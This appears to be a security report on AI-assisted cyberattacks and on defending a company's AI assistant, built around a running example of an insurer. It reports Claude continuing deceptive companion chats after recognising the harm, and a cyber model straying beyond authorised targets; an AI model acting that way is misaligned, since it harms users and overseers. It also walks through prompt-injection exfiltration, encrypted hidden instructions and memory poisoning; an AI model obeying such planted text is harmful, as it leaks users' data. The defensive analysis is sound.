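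Other agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware. If a product detected it, the agents changed, rebuilt and retested the code until nothing flagged it, then prepared the new version for use. Defenders have traditionally slowed such groups by publishing ways to recognise their tools, which forced programmers to spend time on replacements. Anthropic says attackers who automate this work could, "at least in theory", change their tools faster than defenders can publish ways to recognise them.

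The thefts were extensive:

- The group exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.
- It compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and redirected guests to servers that offered them malware.
- It linked its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets.
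- With stolen remote-access credentials, it took over the central account server of a government technology authority in North Africa. It left with more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

### Data theft on stolen AI accounts

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. Their attacks usually started with an exposed password or key. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for secrets that developers had left in the code. The criminals tested what they found, used any working credentials to obtain more, and then went directly to the customer databases.

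One attack on a business software company took only hours from first access to bulk theft. In another, the criminals started with a single developer's stolen token and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A third member of the collective broke into a software provider and used it to reach about 200 of the provider's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. The largest theft Anthropic describes was more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, which the criminals put on a public website to press for a ransom.

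The criminals also stole API keys, the secret codes that let a company's software use a paid AI service. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. A stolen key gives the attacker free computing power, makes the attack look like the victim's own activity, and can be resold. Anthropic says the criminals took these keys from its customers' systems and never breached its own.

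If someone stole the example insurer's key, the provider would see attacks coming from the insurer's account. It might well suspend the account, and the insurer would lose its assistant and still have to pay the bill.

Microsoft, independently of Anthropic, has described a similarly fast attack. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), an intruder at an internet provider planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes, and Microsoft linked the attack to an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI. A company that reviews its security alerts every morning would learn of such an attack long after it ended.

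### Fraud and surveillance

In the largest fraud case in Anthropic's September report, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude playing a character. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 such characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep the conversations going. The studio also hired people to make video calls, which helped convince suspicious users.

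In the surveillance case, one consultant used Claude to design a phone interception system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on locally installed models, so the ban stopped only further design work.

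### Jailbreaks and requests that looked ordinary

Only some of these attackers needed a jailbreak. GTG-1002's operators needed one because Claude's training should have made it refuse to break into a bank. They got round this by claiming that the bank's defences were being tested. Most of the permission claims in the Talos logs worked the same way.

The dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a single conversation revealed the charges or the lie about human users. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few exchanges, including some with people who were seriously ill or distressed, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on anyway.

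An Iranian attacker whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006 used Claude to develop malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the attacker split the work into small web-development jobs, each of which would have been appropriate to do for an honest customer.

Training a model to question claims of permission should help against attackers who falsely claim to have it, but it does little about requests that are harmless in isolation. To detect an attack split into such requests, the provider has to connect activity across many sessions and accounts, and it can miss the connection if the attacker uses another company's model for part of the work.

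### How far to trust the evidence

Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. They show what attackers can do but are a poor guide to how often they do it. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. The dating studio used other companies' models for its pictures and for its human workers' replies. An attacker who does the worst part of a job elsewhere may look fairly harmless to every provider involved.

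Estimates of how much the AI helped are less certain still. Anthropic defines this "uplift" as the harm an attacker caused with AI beyond what would have happened without it. But nobody ran the same attacks without AI, so the comparison depends on the judgement of Anthropic's analysts. The company stands to gain from appearing vigilant, and perhaps from making its models look powerful.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable 5, which has stronger protections than the models in these cases. This is encouraging but limited evidence that those protections work, because Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers.

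Other organisations see some of the same activity through different sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models and on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigates for victims. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports from all sources and had listed 289 AI-assisted attacks by November 17, 2026. AI carried out some of the attack itself in 13 of 80 reported cases (16%) in 2025, compared with 79 of 177 (45%) in 2026. These figures count reports rather than attacks, and 201 of the 289 cases rest on a single independent publisher, so part of the increase may come from researchers looking harder.

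### How much AI adds

The evidence is strongest that jailbroken models increase the speed and volume of attacks. Logs, provider reports and victims' investigations all describe small groups doing work that used to need more people or more time. Anthropic says none of its cases depended on a technique defenders had never seen. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software.

Cheaper attacks can still change who gets attacked. Suppose that breaking into the example insurer takes $20,000 of skilled labour and has a one-in-ten chance of earning a criminal $100,000. The expected income is $10,000, so the criminal would lose $10,000 on average and the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the labour cost to $4,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $6,000, even though the insurer's defences and the value of its data have not changed. These figures are invented, but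 Anthropic also says that lower costs make previously marginal targets worthwhile.

There is less evidence that AI gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack, though there is some. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, with at least two undergraduate operators. The group had AI agents search for flaws around the clock and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Finding such flaws has usually taken rare expertise.

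Attacks also need less supervision than before. SecurityBrief Asia reported in September 2026 that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems to exploit unknown flaws against real victims. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that by November, Google had found a group whose AI system ran a whole attack by itself. Google did not say that this attack used an unknown flaw, and it noted that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. Those traces can help defenders if they react in time.

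### What open-weight models already allow

Better safeguards on commercial models would not stop attackers from using AI, because they can run an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Talos followed one Spanish-speaking attacker who spent a long time trying to get a commercial model to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker then switched to an uncensored model, which complied quickly. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an app's database containing records of more than 1,300 users.

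Attackers have reportedly used DeepSeek's open-weight models in several recent attacks. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Malbear Labs traced a two-week attack to a jailbroken DeepSeek agent. The agent reportedly reached a database holding millions of patient records (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Jailbroken DeepSeek Agent Evades Antivirus in Telecom Attack*). *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (CybersecAsia, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking criminal who also used DeepSeek and accidentally exposed the operation's own servers.

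An attacker banned by one provider may just switch to another model. The ban can still slow them down and leave them with a worse model, and criminals seem to think the leading commercial models are worth some effort to use. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service that advertised its own independent model, actually ran on jailbroken commercial ones.

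## What an attacker can do through a company's own assistant

The attackers in the Talos logs and Anthropic's reports used AI models against other organisations. An attacker may also be able to turn a company's own assistant against the company and its customers. If the assistant already has access to what the attacker wants, the attacker needs no malware or stolen password.

### List the harms first

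A company can't tell whether a filter will help until it has worked out what it is worried about.

A company does better to start by listing everything the assistant can read, every tool it can call and every place its output goes. For each item, the company then writes down what an outside attacker could do with it, how the attacker would get that far, and how large the loss could be.

For the example insurer, one entry is the payment tool. Anyone who can send a claim email might be able to trigger a false payout. The $500 limit applies to each payment separately, so a hijacked assistant that made one $480 payment every ten seconds would pay out $172,800 in an hour. The figures are invented, but the insurer can see from them that it also needs a limit on total payments.

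### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described the underlying problem decades ago in a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can run. The operating system let the compiler write to a billing file so that it could record each customer's usage. Customers couldn't write to that file themselves, but they could tell the compiler where to save its debugging notes. If a customer gave the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote the bills.

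No security check failed. The system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, and it was, according to *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides. The compiler had both its own authority and the customer's, and it used its own for a request that should have depended on the customer's.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that someone tricks into using that access for them. An AI assistant fits this description well. A stranger who emails the example insurer can't open its claims database or move its money, but the assistant that reads the email can do both. If the email tricks the assistant into querying the database, the database receives a valid request from an authorised program.

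Programmers can repair a compiler like Tymshare's because they know which part of its input is the file name and can make the compiler use the customer's permissions for that file. A language model's input isn't separated in this way, which is why David C calls the model "inherently" confusable. A company can still reduce the assistant's authority.

An attacker can do five main things with a confused assistant. These differ in what access the attacker needs and in how much the model's refusal training helps prevent them.

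### Disclosing data

To steal data, an attacker needs a way to get text to the assistant and a way to receive its answer. A dishonest customer who can chat with the assistant has both. An outsider can often supply the text by email or on a web page, but still has to find a way to receive the answer.

Refusal training is mostly irrelevant, because the attacker uses the assistant for ordinary tasks, such as searching an inbox or summarising a file. Training the model to ignore instructions in documents helps more, but it has not been enough to stop the attacks researchers have demonstrated on major products.

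The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Security researchers at Aim Labs discovered the attack, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse in *EchoLeak*. The attacker only had to email an employee who used Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow instructions hidden in the email. Copilot then put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

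Microsoft had protections against each part of this, and all of them had gaps:

- Its injection filter missed the instructions because they read like an ordinary request to a colleague.
- The software that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- Copilot could load images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere.

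The EchoLeak attack could expose anything that Copilot could retrieve from the employee's emails and files. Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to steal data.

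The fix closed one route but didn't remove the underlying weakness. On December 3, 2026, members of the same team, who now work for Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on the same product. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click, meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), all three began with an unread email and differed in how they got the data out. One again used an image, this time through Microsoft's Bing service. Another hid the data in a link inside a document that Copilot had created, and the data left when Microsoft's background software processed the file. The third got past the network restrictions on the tool that Copilot uses to run code.

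Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code tool on September 17 and the other two routes in mid-November, and Cato knows of no customers who were affected. Some of the abilities Copilot had gained since EchoLeak had created new ways for data to leak.

**The Copilot password leak.** In August 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed an attack it named CoSnitch. A link opened Copilot in the victim's browser and immediately ran a request the attacker had written (Varonis, *CoSnitch*, 2026). The victim had to click the link but didn't have to type or approve anything. In a test, Copilot found an email containing a password in a connected Gmail account, and could then send what it had found to an outside server by fetching web pages. The attack could also reach files, calendar entries and earlier chats.

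The attacker's request arrived as if the user had typed it, so it had the user's full authority. Training a model to distrust documents would therefore not have stopped this attack.

Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) attributes the flaw to the enterprise version of Copilot, but Varonis says it was in Copilot Personal, and the United Nations University (UNU) also describes it as a flaw in the consumer product. It could still harm employers, because staff may connect a personal assistant to accounts that hold work data. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence of real attacks.

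Two days after those patches, the security company Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), which describes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. A user asked Grok to summarise a web page that contained encrypted instructions and what was needed to decrypt them. A filter that only reads text can't detect the instructions because it doesn't run the decryption. Grok can run code, so it decrypted them itself and received them as the output of its own program. Adversa AI argues that the model trusted this output more than it would have trusted the same words on the page.

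Without warning the user or asking for confirmation, Grok then sent out the user's name, approximate location and subscription level, and everything they had typed in the conversation. This too was a demonstration. Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on June 3. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not reply to two further messages in August. The attack still worked on August 19.

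Adversa AI also used encrypted text to jailbreak Google's Gemini, which produced content about building an incendiary weapon. Adversa AI did not report this to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, but the technique had become much less successful by August. The two results show that the distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters little to an attacker, because hiding text from a filter is useful for both.

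These findings all come from companies that sell security products, and Adversa AI recommends its own in its report. Microsoft's patches are good evidence that the Copilot flaws were real. The Grok finding has less independent support because xAI has not explained what it found.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) calls the combination behind such attacks a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model is still easy to fool.

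### Taking unauthorised actions

An assistant with read-only access can leak data. If an assistant also has tools that make changes, an attacker may be able to use it to delete files, alter records or move money. The attacker still needs a way to get text to the assistant, but not a way to get data out, because running the tool does the harm. Refusal training offers little protection when the action is part of the assistant's job, as with the fraudster's false theft claim.

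Published cases of this kind are harder to find than cases of data theft. CoderLegion's *Exploiting LLM Agency*, a blog post, describes a "heist" in which Grok decoded a Morse code message and treated it as a valid instruction to transfer 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency. A single blog post is too weak a basis for estimating the risk, but the mechanism resembles the one Adversa AI demonstrated, in which the model decodes text that a filter can't read and then acts on it. Adversa AI expects the danger to be greater for agents that write code or handle money, since they have more powerful credentials and routinely make outside connections.

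### Passing harmful output to another system

An assistant's answer often goes into another program, such as a web browser, a database or a spreadsheet. If that program acts on the answer without checking it, an attacker who controls the wording can attack the program through the assistant. EchoLeak's last step worked this way. Copilot only wrote an image address, and the browser leaked the data by connecting to it.

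The attacker needs to influence the output and have some idea of which program will receive it. Refusal training may help if the output is recognisable malware, but it is unlikely to help with a link or a short database command, because assistants routinely produce these for honest users. The receiving program has to check the assistant's text as strictly as it would check input from an unknown user.

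An attacker can also plant instructions in the assistant's own memory. Varonis found that a web page could do this to Copilot when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instruction then applied to every later conversation until the user found and deleted it. In one test, the researchers used this to make Copilot tell the user that a known software flaw posed no risk. Changing the password did not remove the instruction, so a company that responds to an attack by resetting passwords and closing sessions would leave it in place.

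### Running up costs

Providers usually charge for a hosted model by the amount of text it reads and writes. An attacker can waste a company's money by sending many requests, or by sending a few that lead an agent through a long series of steps. Some people will run up costs without meaning harm, for example by using a shop's free assistant for homework.

Suppose an ordinary request costs the example insurer two cents, so its 50,000 daily requests cost $1,000. An attacker sends 5,000 more, each worded to keep the assistant searching and rewriting until the request has cost $2. Traffic rises by 10%, but the day's bill rises from $1,000 to $11,000. A company that only watches the number of requests could easily miss the attack.

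An attacker can run up a company's bill by giving its assistant long tasks. This takes no more access than any customer has, and for the insurer an email address would be enough. Refusal training doesn't prevent this, because providers have no reason to train models to refuse long tasks. An attacker who steals the company's model key can also run up its bill, without using the assistant.

### Making statements the company must answer for

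A company may have to honour what its assistant tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Nobody had attacked that chatbot. A customer who deliberately tricks one, like the buyer of the $1 car in OpenAI's example, would probably have a much weaker legal claim, but the company might still have to argue about it in public. An honest customer might also rely on a false statement that an attacker had planted in something the assistant read.

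Anyone who can talk to the assistant has enough access to try this. Refusal training matters more here than for the other four outcomes, because providers train models not to produce threats, slurs or dangerous advice. A model with strong safeguards therefore helps considerably when the company's concern is an embarrassing screenshot of such an answer. It helps much less against a false promise of a refund, because that looks like ordinary customer service.

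### Breaches that have nothing to do with the model

News reports often use "AI breach" for any security failure at an AI product. In March 2023, for instance, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in an open-source library had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. No one had tricked the model, and a model that followed every rule would not have prevented the leak. Programmers could find the bug and permanently fix it.

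A company that reads about a breach should ask whether it would still have happened if the model had behaved perfectly. If so, the remedy is ordinary software security, and the case is not evidence about jailbreaks or prompt injection.

Many attacks exploit both an ordinary software flaw and a model that is easy to confuse. CoSnitch relied on a web feature that ran a request as soon as a page opened, which Microsoft could fix like any other bug. EchoLeak needed both a model that followed a stranger's instructions and a gap in the list of approved sites. The software flaw is usually easier to repair, which is a reason to repair it quickly. Because that repair doesn't change the model, a vendor can truthfully announce that it has fixed a flaw while the model stays as easy to confuse as before.

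Severity scores alone don't show which cases deserve attention either. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw that Varonis found, as critical even though it scored only 6.5 out of 10. The score was lower because the victim had to click a link, but in a company with thousands of employees, somebody probably will.

### The example insurer, step by step

In an invented case, a stranger emails an insurer a claim for storm damage and hides instructions for the company's assistant in the description. The attack can end in stolen data, a false payment or both.

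| Step | What happens | Kind of control that could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The malicious claim email arrives | Filtering of incoming messages |
| 2 | The assistant reads the email and follows the hidden instructions | Isolation: a model without tools reads the email and passes on only fixed details, such as the policy number and date |
| 3 | The assistant searches other customers' records | Least privilege: the search tool returns only the claim in hand |
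| 4a | The assistant sends the records out in a reply or a link | Limits on where its output can go and what it can contain |
| 4b | The assistant issues a $480 payment to the attacker | A check of the claim and bank details by ordinary software, or approval by a person |
| 5 | The attacker repeats the attack with new emails | Logging and alerts, a limit on total payments, and a way to switch the tool off |

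Step 4a is possible even though the insurer's assistant has no tool for sending email. If the insurer sends the assistant's answers to claimants, the reply carries the data out. If employees read the answers in a browser, an image could do so, as in EchoLeak. The list of harms therefore has to include the places where output goes as well as the tools.

The attacker may also be a genuine policyholder. Sending replies only to the address on file would then deliver other customers' records to the attacker. A search tool that can't return those records would prevent this, but it would not stop a false payment, because the attacker can write hidden instructions that skip step 3 and request the money directly. The insurer therefore needs at least one reliable control on each branch.

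The control at step 1 has to detect the attack to stop it, but most of those from step 3 onwards don't. If the incoming filter catches 95% of malicious emails, an attacker who sends 100 can expect five to get through. If the payment software pays only claims that an employee has already approved, and only into the bank account on file for each claim, it will reject all five resulting payment requests even if nothing has detected that the assistant was fooled.

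## Controlling who can use the model

A stranger who emails the example insurer can reach the model only through the assistant and the checks around it, but someone who steals the insurer's API key for the model can bypass both and send requests straight to the provider. The insurer must therefore control who can use its paid account with the provider as well as who can use the assistant.

### LLMjacking

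LLMjacking is the use of a company's paid model access without permission. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the practice to May 2024. The main evidence on its cost is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which appeared on November 2 and draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated that year. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in one day. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

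Most of the thieves started with a stolen or exposed cloud credential, such as the key to a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. One group collected AI keys that programmers had left in public code on GitHub. *LLMjacking* (Marc David, 2026) explains that the group tested each key by asking a model for a single token of output, and that the victim's detection tools missed these tests. Attackers also used stolen cloud credentials to switch on an AI service that some victims had never used, then ran up the bill within minutes or hours.

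Google found that some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others run services that pool and resell stolen access, which it calls LLM Mixers. One of these, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) puts the price of a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. An attacker who supplied the service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

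Unit 42, the incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says many of the buyers are developers looking for cheap access. It adds that states can also use such resellers to train competing models cheaply. Unit 42 has seen resellers start using an exposed key within minutes, and says victims have very little chance of recovering the money.

Google and Unit 42 both report bills of nearly $1 million. Both sell security services and mostly see companies that needed help, so their figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones. Small accounts are also at risk. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes an increase that took two days.

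### Start with an inventory

A company can't protect a key it has forgotten, so the first step is to list every model, account and key, with an owner and a purpose for each. The list should include cloud accounts where nobody uses AI, because attackers can switch on AI services there. The company can block activation in those accounts. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident.

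The second step is to put staff access behind the company's own sign-in. Employees use one company account for every approved AI service, instead of separate or shared passwords, and the company can require a second proof of identity. A thief with a fake login page can capture a password and a texted code, but a hardware security key resists this because it responds only to the genuine site. Google recommends this kind of phishing-resistant sign-in for cloud and developer accounts too, since anyone who controls those accounts can often create new keys for accessing the model.

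Applications need identities too, so the third step is to give each one its own. If the insurer's assistant and its internal report writer share a key, a leak from either exposes both, and the insurer can't tell from the bill which one leaked. With separate identities, the insurer can shut off the report writer without stopping claims.

Each identity should also have few permissions. Red Sky Alliance describes a case from the security company Fortinet in which a leaked key had full administrator rights over a cloud account. The attacker used it to create a new user and subscribe to AI models. The attacker could not have done either with a key that could only call one model.

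### Credentials that expire

An access key works like a credit card number, because anyone who has it can spend on the account. Unlike an encryption key, it doesn't scramble data. Many keys stay valid until somebody cancels them, so one that leaked last year may still work today.

The fourth step is to replace these with short-lived credentials. Aembit's *Securing your applications' access to LLM APIs*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes a system in which the application stores no key. When the application needs the model, a separate service verifies its identity using evidence from the system it runs on, checks whether the company's policy allows the call, and supplies a credential. If the credential expires after an hour, a thief who copies it can use it for at most an hour. At $100,000 a day, an hour of use still costs about $4,200. A thief who controls the application's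 machine may also be able to request new credentials, so expiry helps most when only the credential has leaked.

If a provider accepts only a long-lived key, the company can keep the key in a gateway, a program that passes requests from its applications to the provider. *Security for Legal SaaS* points out that a thief who breaks into an application would then get only an internal credential that works through the gateway. This makes the gateway a more valuable target, and Google expects criminals to look for flaws in this kind of routing software.

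The fifth step is to keep secrets out of code and prompts. Programmers copy code between machines and sometimes publish it by mistake, so automated scans should look for keys before anyone saves the code to a shared repository. If a scan finds a key that has already been shared, the company should cancel it, because deleting the line leaves the key in older versions of the code. A secret in the assistant's instructions is no safer, since a user may get the model to repeat it. The software that runs the tools can add the secret after the model writes a tool call, so the model never receives it.

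### What a spending cap saves and costs

According to Unit 42, many providers don't limit how much an account can use, to avoid interrupting customers' work. The sixth step is for the company to set its own quotas for each user, each application and each day.

The table applies Google's figure of $100,000 a day to the example insurer. The last row is realistic because the criminals Anthropic calls GTG-50014 used one stolen key for about three weeks.

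| Time until the insurer finds the theft | Loss without a cap | Largest bill with a $2,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 days | $300,000 | $6,000 |
| 21 days | $2,100,000 | $42,000 |

The cap has to reject requests, since an alert does nothing until someone reads it. It also has to apply at the provider, because a thief with the provider's key can bypass any limit in the insurer's own gateway. Unit 42 warns that attackers who take over a developer's account can remove billing limits and turn off alerts. The people who create keys should therefore not be able to raise the cap.

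A spending cap can also cut off legitimate users. The insurer normally spends $1,000 a day, so a $2,000 cap allows twice its usual use. If a hailstorm triples the day's requests to 150,000, the cap stops the assistant after 100,000, and the remaining 50,000 fail on a day when customers badly need help. A thief can cause the same outage by spending the whole allowance in under half an hour. Readers of the TechSpot story disagreed over whether providers should halt an account when its use jumps, since a product launch can look much like a theft.

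The insurer can reduce these costs by giving the claims assistant its own allowance and having someone on call who can raise it. The insurer also needs limits over shorter periods. Shivam (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At two cents each, those requests would cost the insurer almost $4,000, and it could owe that money before the charges appeared in a slow billing system. The assistant normally handles about 35 requests a minute. A limit of 350 a minute would leave room for busy periods but let through only 700 of the attacker's requests.

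Quotas for each user limit how much money people can waste through the assistant itself. If each policy has an allowance of $5 a day, an attacker would need 2,000 policies to add $10,000 to the insurer's daily bill. The insurer should track usage by policy instead of by email address, because anyone can create more addresses. Messages that match no policy can share one small allowance.

### Separating customers and removing access

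The seventh step is to separate customers from one another. Every conversation, uploaded file and saved answer should belong to one customer, and ordinary software should take that customer's identity from the sign-in. If the software takes it from the message, anyone can pose as another customer by typing that person's policy number. Saved answers need particular care because an insurer that reuses replies to save money could send one customer's claim details to another who asks a similar question.

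The eighth step is to revoke access when people leave or projects end. Disabling an employee's sign-in may not end sessions that are already open, and it doesn't cancel a key the employee copied, so the company also has to close the sessions and replace the key. When a trial project ends, its owner should delete its identities and keys, or they will keep working unmonitored. Revocation hurts resellers. Jet Night has announced several outages, which Markovic thinks probably happened because victims had found the thefts and cancelled their keys.

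### Accounts the company doesn't know about

All eight steps fail if an employee uses an account the organisation doesn't manage. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer pastes customers' letters into a personal chatbot account because it writes better replies than the approved tool. The account isn't in the insurer's inventory or protected by its sign-in, and the insurer's quotas and customer separation don't apply. When the handler leaves, the insurer can't close the account, and the letters stay in the chat history.

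The handler might even buy access from criminals without realising it. Marc David has seen many Reddit threads that offer "unlimited premium AI" for around $20 a month. Unit 42 warns that resellers may send requests to a worse model than the one advertised, and that users risk having their sessions searched for sensitive data.

Google recommends scanning cloud systems for unapproved AI tools, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). Such a scan can find a service that a developer switched on, but not a chatbot on an employee's own phone. A ban alone will probably just lead staff to hide what they use. They have less reason to hide it if the approved tool is good and new requests get a quick answer.

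### Identity checks for dangerous abilities

A provider can check who is asking before it relaxes a safeguard, which its model can't do. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic now directs higher-risk requests that both attackers and defenders might make through a verification programme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals. The company's generally available models block most cyber work.

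OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue makes some models refuse less often when a verified user does defensive work, such as analysing malware. Red also covers simulated attacks and gives access to specialised models. Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, register a hardware security key and verify their identity. OpenAI may still turn them down. Only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires them to pass a business check and enforce company sign-in. By default, their software can reach the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only from approved network addresses.

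Verification makes a large difference to what the models will do. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's figures for advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0% of them, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. A stolen Red account would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, which is a good reason for the stricter sign-in rules.

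An identity check doesn't control what the person does next. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised, and tested it by placing easily hacked systems around its assigned task. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. This is good evidence that the model rarely strays by itself, but little evidence of how it behaves when a verified user lies about which targets are authorised.

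Critics object that verification excludes people who need the tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its programme more widely. Quartz (2026) reports that lawmakers and others also criticised limits on sharing the vulnerabilities that participants found, because smaller organisations could lose out. Anthropic's three levels should help, but its programme still excludes free accounts, and OpenAI's Red level excludes individual applicants. A volunteer who maintains software that thousands of companies use may have no employer to apply for them.

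The other objection concerns privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. A tester's conversations may describe a client's unfixed security flaws, so the provider's records could be worth stealing. OpenAI doesn't automatically stop retaining data when it approves an applicant, so organisations that want it to stop have to arrange that separately.

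These demands are reasonable for someone who wants help writing working attacks, but would be excessive for someone asking about an insurance claim. The insurer's assistant does not need to be able to help write attacks, and OpenAI forbids customers to use Daybreak in products for the public.

### What a valid login leaves open

A policyholder can pass every identity check and then talk the insurer's AI assistant into paying a false claim. These checks give the insurer a name to investigate, which may deter some fraudsters, but they don't make the model harder to jailbreak.

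An attacker can also take over a session after the real user has signed in. One group in Google's report, UNC6993, ran a fake page that invited people to join a group of AI users. The page sent them to the genuine AI service and tricked them into copying back data that contained an active access token, the code that keeps a user signed in. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) explains that the token let the attackers bypass both the password and the second check. A hardware key would not have helped, because the victims had signed in to the real site. Shorter sessions would have given the attackers less time to use the token.

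The CoSnitch attack on Copilot ran the attacker's request inside the victim's session, which meant the attacker didn't need a stolen token. The service had correctly identified the user, so the possible damage depended on what that user's assistant could read and do.

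## Limiting what the assistant can read and do

If an attacker takes over a policyholder's session with the example insurer's assistant, the software that runs the assistant's tools still controls which records the assistant fetches and which payments it makes. In that software, ordinary code outside the model should decide what the assistant may do, regardless of the model's output. If the output includes a claim that a manager has approved an exception, the code checks the claims system for the approval and blocks the payment if it finds none.

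Filters can't replace this rule, because they look for suspicious text and don't check who is allowed to access what. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026) warns that "you can't filter away broken authorization". Even a perfectly written injection should fail because the assistant doesn't have permission to access the data it targets.

A list of permitted actions isn't enough either, so the code has to take account of the agent's task as well as its tools. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The company may have approved the vendor, and the price may be under the agent's limit, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

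### Searching only what the user may read

The easiest way to build a document search is to let it read everything and instruct the model to show each user only their own files. An attacker who gets the model to ignore that instruction can then read everyone's. A safer search leaves out forbidden documents before the model receives any text:

1. When the company adds a document to the search index, the software stores a list of who may read it.
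2. When someone asks a question, the software takes their identity from the sign-in.
3. It searches only the documents that this person may read.
4. Before it passes a result to the model, it checks the permission again in the original system, because the person may have lost access since step 1.

With these permissions, an attacker who hijacks a customer's session at the example insurer can reach one record instead of 400,000, and would have to hijack 100 customers' sessions to reach 100 records.

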